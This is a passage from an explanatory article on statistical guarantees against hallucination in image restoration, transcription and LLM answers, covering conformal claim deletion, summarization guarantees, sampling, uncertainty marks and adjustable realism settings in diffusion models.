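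Cohen and colleagues describe two improvements by other researchers. One produces a mask that highlights uncertain regions of a restored image, with a statistical guarantee. The other accounts for how nearby pixels vary together, and its ranges contain the whole true image with a probability the user chooses. *CHEM* (2025) replaces pixels with wavelets, which describe patterns at several scales, and uses the ranges to estimate how much a network hallucinates. Its mathematical guarantee again applies to an average over a set of test images.

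The developers have to calibrate on digits to certify a digit. Suppose the score is 1 minus the probability that a recogniser gave to the correct digit, and the threshold comes out at 0.75. The system then lists every digit with a probability of at least 25%. It would list 0 and 1 for the plate whose central digit is 0, 1 or 8 with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Over many similar plates, such lists contain the right digit at least 90% of the time, but this one would be wrong if the digit were 8.

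A guarantee about single characters is also weaker than one about the whole plate. If the list for each of seven characters is guaranteed to be right at least 90% of the time, all seven lists are guaranteed to be right together only at least 30% of the time. If the errors were independent, the figure would be 48%. Developers who want a 90% guarantee for the whole plate must calibrate on complete plates.

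### Deleting claims until the rest are safe

A written answer has no margin to widen, but it can say less. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, built a system that removes doubtful claims from answers written by the language model GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into separate claims.
2. The system gives each claim a confidence score. One of the best ways to do this was to generate five more answers and count how many contained the same claim.
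3. For a set of calibration questions, people mark which claims are correct. Each question's conformal score is the lowest cutoff above which all the remaining claims are correct.
4. The conformal formula picks one cutoff from these scores. In new answers, the system deletes every claim below it.
5. GPT-4 joins the remaining claims into a text.

With a 10% allowance, at least 90% of answers should contain no false claims. This is stricter than requiring 90% of claims to be true. The guarantee depends on the last step neither adding nor removing anything.

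Mohri and Hashimoto tested the system on 50 requests for short biographies, 50 search questions and 50 mathematics problems. They raised the share of biographies without a false claim from about 25% to about 80% by deleting roughly half the claims. The share of answers without a false claim rose by about 15 percentage points for the search questions, where they deleted a quarter of the claims, and by about as much for the mathematics problems, where they deleted a tenth. The shortened biography of one Canadian journalist still described his career but no longer gave his date of birth or his award nominations.

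The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly calibrated on half of each set of 50 and tested on the other half, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. With 999 calibration cases, the true rate would typically be within about one point of the target.

### How little can remain

Later tests with smaller models show that a strict target can remove most of the claims. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) studied systems that search for documents in several rounds before answering, using two language models and three collections of questions. Without deletions, the documents fully supported 56% to 76% of the answers. With a 95% target, the rate rose to 95.8% to 97.2%, but only 4% to 31% of the claims remained, and 49% to 90% of the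 answers were empty.

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. The table shows what was left of GPT-4o mini's answers to two of the collections.

| Questions | Target | Answers with any content | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries | 80% | 64.6% | 44.7% | 70.3% |
| Search queries | 90% | 32.0% | 19.7% | 73.9% |
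| Search queries | 95% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| Trivia | 80% | 92.6% | 81.4% | 80.7% |
| Trivia | 90% | 78.0% | 60.3% | 89.5% |
| Trivia | 95% | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |

For the search queries, a stricter target mostly produced more empty answers and barely improved the others. At the 95% target, only about 72% of the answers with content were fully supported. The system met its target over all questions, including those with empty answers, but this does not guarantee the same rate among the answers with content.

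These figures are rough. Each test used 30 questions, so 9.7% is about three answers per test, though Rehman and Yeh averaged over 100 ways of dividing the questions. The language model that wrote the answers also judged whether the documents supported them. The confidence score was crude too, because it measured how similar a claim was to a retrieved document, and "the council approved the plan" is very similar to "the council rejected the plan". With a better score, the method would delete fewer true claims before reaching the false ones.

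*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the assumptions fail. Calibrating on claims written by GPT-4 and then filtering a different model's output could push the share of fully correct answers below the target, most clearly in mathematics.

They also replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, keeping only falsehoods that the tested model rated as something it could have written. The share of fully correct answers dropped sharply as the number of falsehoods rose. Adding enough falsehoods to the calibration set restored the promised rate, but many more answers were empty because the scores could not separate the true claims from the false ones.

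Chen and colleagues found that small programs for checking whether a reference text implies a claim worked at least as well as asking a large language model for its confidence, and used less than a hundredth of the computation.

Deleting claims one at a time can also damage an argument. If a solution says "x is 3, so x² is 9" and the system deletes the first half, the second half has no support. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that treating claims independently suits biographies but fails for reasoning. It describes a method that keeps each claim together with the steps it rests on, which requires knowing what those steps are. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead draws whole answers from the part of the model's distribution where confidence in the claims is high, and calibrates how high that confidence must be. These answers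 met the factuality target and were more useful than answers with claims deleted, especially when the claims depended on one another.

### A promise about omissions

Deleting claims protects the reader from false statements but makes omissions worse. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead guarantees a limit on omissions. Its system scores the importance of every sentence in a document and copies those above a cutoff into the summary. It chooses the cutoff using 100 calibration documents in which the important sentences are known, so that new summaries keep, for example, all the important sentences in at least 90% of documents.

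This calculation is similar to the earlier one. For each calibration document, the system finds the highest cutoff that still keeps enough important sentences. With 100 documents and a 10% allowance, it uses the tenth smallest of these cutoffs.

What a guarantee promises depends on who decides what is important. Kuwahara and colleagues note that a doctor and an administrator may want different things from the same hospital notes, and each can calibrate the system with their own labels. In one collection of doctor-patient conversations, GPT-4o mini labeled 81% of the sentences as important, so a summary that kept all of them would be hardly any shorter than the conversation.

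Copied sentences tend to read badly, so Kuwahara and colleagues tried having a language model rewrite them. The guarantee doesn't cover the rewritten sentences, because the model may drop or change something.

### Asking the system more than once

Several outputs for the same input can show a reader what the system is uncertain about. For the plate with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, five random samples all show the same digit only 3.4% of the time. Otherwise, the samples differ, and the reader can see that the picture doesn't determine the digit.

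This works only if the probabilities are right and the system samples from them. If a system has wrongly put 95% of the probability on 0, all five samples show a 0 about 77% of the time. A sharpener with no random input shows the same digit every time. Similarly, the two-run study of Whisper could miss errors that appeared in both runs.

A few sampled images can easily miss a rare possibility, even when the probabilities are accurate. If a patient has a 1% chance of a lesion that the scan did not measure, five sampled images have less than a 5% chance of including it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 299 samples.

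Agreement between runs does not guarantee that a claim is true, but conformal calibration can use it to provide a guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto's system counts how often a claim recurs across runs, then uses questions with known answers to measure how often recurring claims are false. If GPT-4 repeats a falsehood in every answer to a question, and does so for many calibration questions, the system raises the recurrence cutoff until almost no claims pass. Recurring errors therefore lead to shorter answers, and the guarantee still covers only questions like those in the calibration set.

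### Leaving a gap, and labelling what filled it

When the input does not settle the answer, a system can decline to give one. A transcriber that writes "inaudible" over a burst of noise states nothing false, but it may discard useful evidence. If a smudged digit has a 70% chance of being a 6 and a 30% chance of being an 8, "6 or 8, probably 6" is just as honest as "illegible" and gives the reader more information.

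Marks like these are only as reliable as the system's ability to detect inaudible or illegible passages. Training can improve this ability. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with whispered speech, which is hard to tell from background noise because it lacks the pitch of a normal voice. A recogniser sensitive enough to catch whispers also tends to transcribe noise as words.

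A small additional network predicts the pitch of the voice and the content of hidden stretches of the sound. The recogniser gives less weight to moments where the pitch prediction fails. The network also passes on a general signal about the quality of the recording.

A new speech recognition system was tested on 1,000 clips of machine hum, wind and similar noise, some with speech too faint to transcribe. It wrote text for 4.5% of the clips, while four other systems did so for 25% to 36%. It also had the lowest error rate on whispered Chinese, getting 1.31% of characters wrong, compared with 1.58% for the next best system. It invented less text without becoming less accurate on quiet speech, so the other systems had room to improve at both. Part of the gain may come from the training data, which included recordings of pure noise.

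An empty transcript can mean either that nobody spoke or that somebody spoke and the system could not understand the words. Readers can tell that something may be missing only if the transcript includes a mark such as "inaudible".

Labels for generated content provide a different kind of guarantee, about where pixels came from rather than whether they are correct. A camera's software can mark with certainty which parts of a photograph came from a generative model. With a learned codec, every pixel comes from the decoder, so such a label would cover the whole picture and wouldn't help anyone find an incorrect digit.

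### One model with a setting for realism

Developers can also let the user choose the balance between accuracy and realism. This used to require separate models, or retraining a model for each balance. With recent methods, the user can adjust the balance while a single model runs.

Wang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Traversing Distortion-Perception Tradeoff using a Single Score-Based Generative Model*, start from an ordinary diffusion model, which adds a little fresh random noise at each step. They multiply the variance of the fresh noise by a number λ between 0 and 1. At 0 the result approaches the posterior mean, and at 1 it is a posterior sample. If the posterior is a normal distribution with variance v, the expected squared error is

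v · (1 + λ)

so it doubles between the two ends. Wang and colleagues prove that no system can do better for a normal posterior, when a judge of realism also sees the degraded input, as in Cohen and colleagues' uncertainty bound.

On heavily blurred and noisy portraits, the results were accurate but soft at λ = 0 and looked natural at λ = 1, though small details then differed from the real face. An earlier adjustable method, based on a GAN, had to average 64 sampled images to match the new method's error at λ = 0.9. The GAN also failed on images noisier than those it was trained on, whereas the diffusion model did not need retraining.

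The single model by Zilberstein and colleagues has a similar setting, which controls how far ahead the model looks along the path from noise to image. With 90% of the pixels missing from pictures of animals' faces, moving the setting from one end to the other lowered PSNR from 24.99 to 23.23 decibels and improved FID from 13.49 to 9.11. The drop in PSNR means about 50% more squared error. The error need not double here, because FID does not compare each output with its input.

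The setting was less predictable when a whole square of the picture was missing. Near the realistic end of its range, turning it further toward realism no longer reliably made the result more realistic. Zilberstein and colleagues attribute this to the unmeasured pixels lying together in one block. Unfortunately, a generative model also has to fill in the most detail without measurements in such cases.

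Compression can work the same way. In *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion*, Wang, Bi and Zhang (2026) describe a system whose encoder sends a noisy version of the image, with more noise for smaller files. The decoder removes the noise with a pretrained diffusion model, and a setting from 0 to 1 moves the result from low error to high realism. They prove that this achieves the best possible combination of file size, error and realism for single normally distributed numbers, if the encoder can handle many of them at once.

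The recipient can therefore make both versions from one file and compare them. If the realistic version shows a crisp 8 and the accurate one shows a smear, the file doesn't contain enough information to identify the digit. A phone could show the realistic version by default and switch to the accurate one when the user zooms in on a number.

This comparison can provide a warning, but it cannot guarantee faithfulness. Both versions rely on the same model, so if the model assigns 95% probability to the wrong digit, both will show that digit almost equally clearly. Both would also usually miss a rare lesion that the scanner did not measure.

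### Which promise suits which task

The first row of the table separates errors that a better model could remove from errors that would remain because the input lacks the information needed to correct them. The other rows show what each kind of assurance can offer for the task.

| | Image enhancement | Transcription | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the information there? | Missing where several originals fit the input. A better model cannot remove all error. | Missing where noise hides a word, so some error would remain. Present in clear speech and silence, where a better model could remove it. | Present in the source. A better model could remove all false statements. |
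| Exact recovery | Only if someone still has the original, as in compression | Keep the recording and link the text to it | Copy sentences, or link each claim to its source |
| Agreement with the data | Rules out images that conflict with the measurements and leaves the rest free | Can expose words without matching sound, but a noisy sound may fit several words | Can expose unsupported claims, if the checker is reliable |
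| Conformal prediction | A list of possible digits that is right in, say, 90% of similar cases | A list of possible words, with the same kind of promise | A limit on how many summaries contain false claims, or omit important sentences |
| Several outputs | Show which details vary, and miss confident errors | Catch inventions that change between runs | Catch claims that change between runs |
| Marks | "Illegible" for a sign, or a label on generated areas | "Inaudible" | "Not stated in the source" |
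| Adjustable realism | Lets the user compare a cautious image with a sharp one | Of little use, because ordinary text has no blurred form | Closest equivalent is a choice between quotation and paraphrase |
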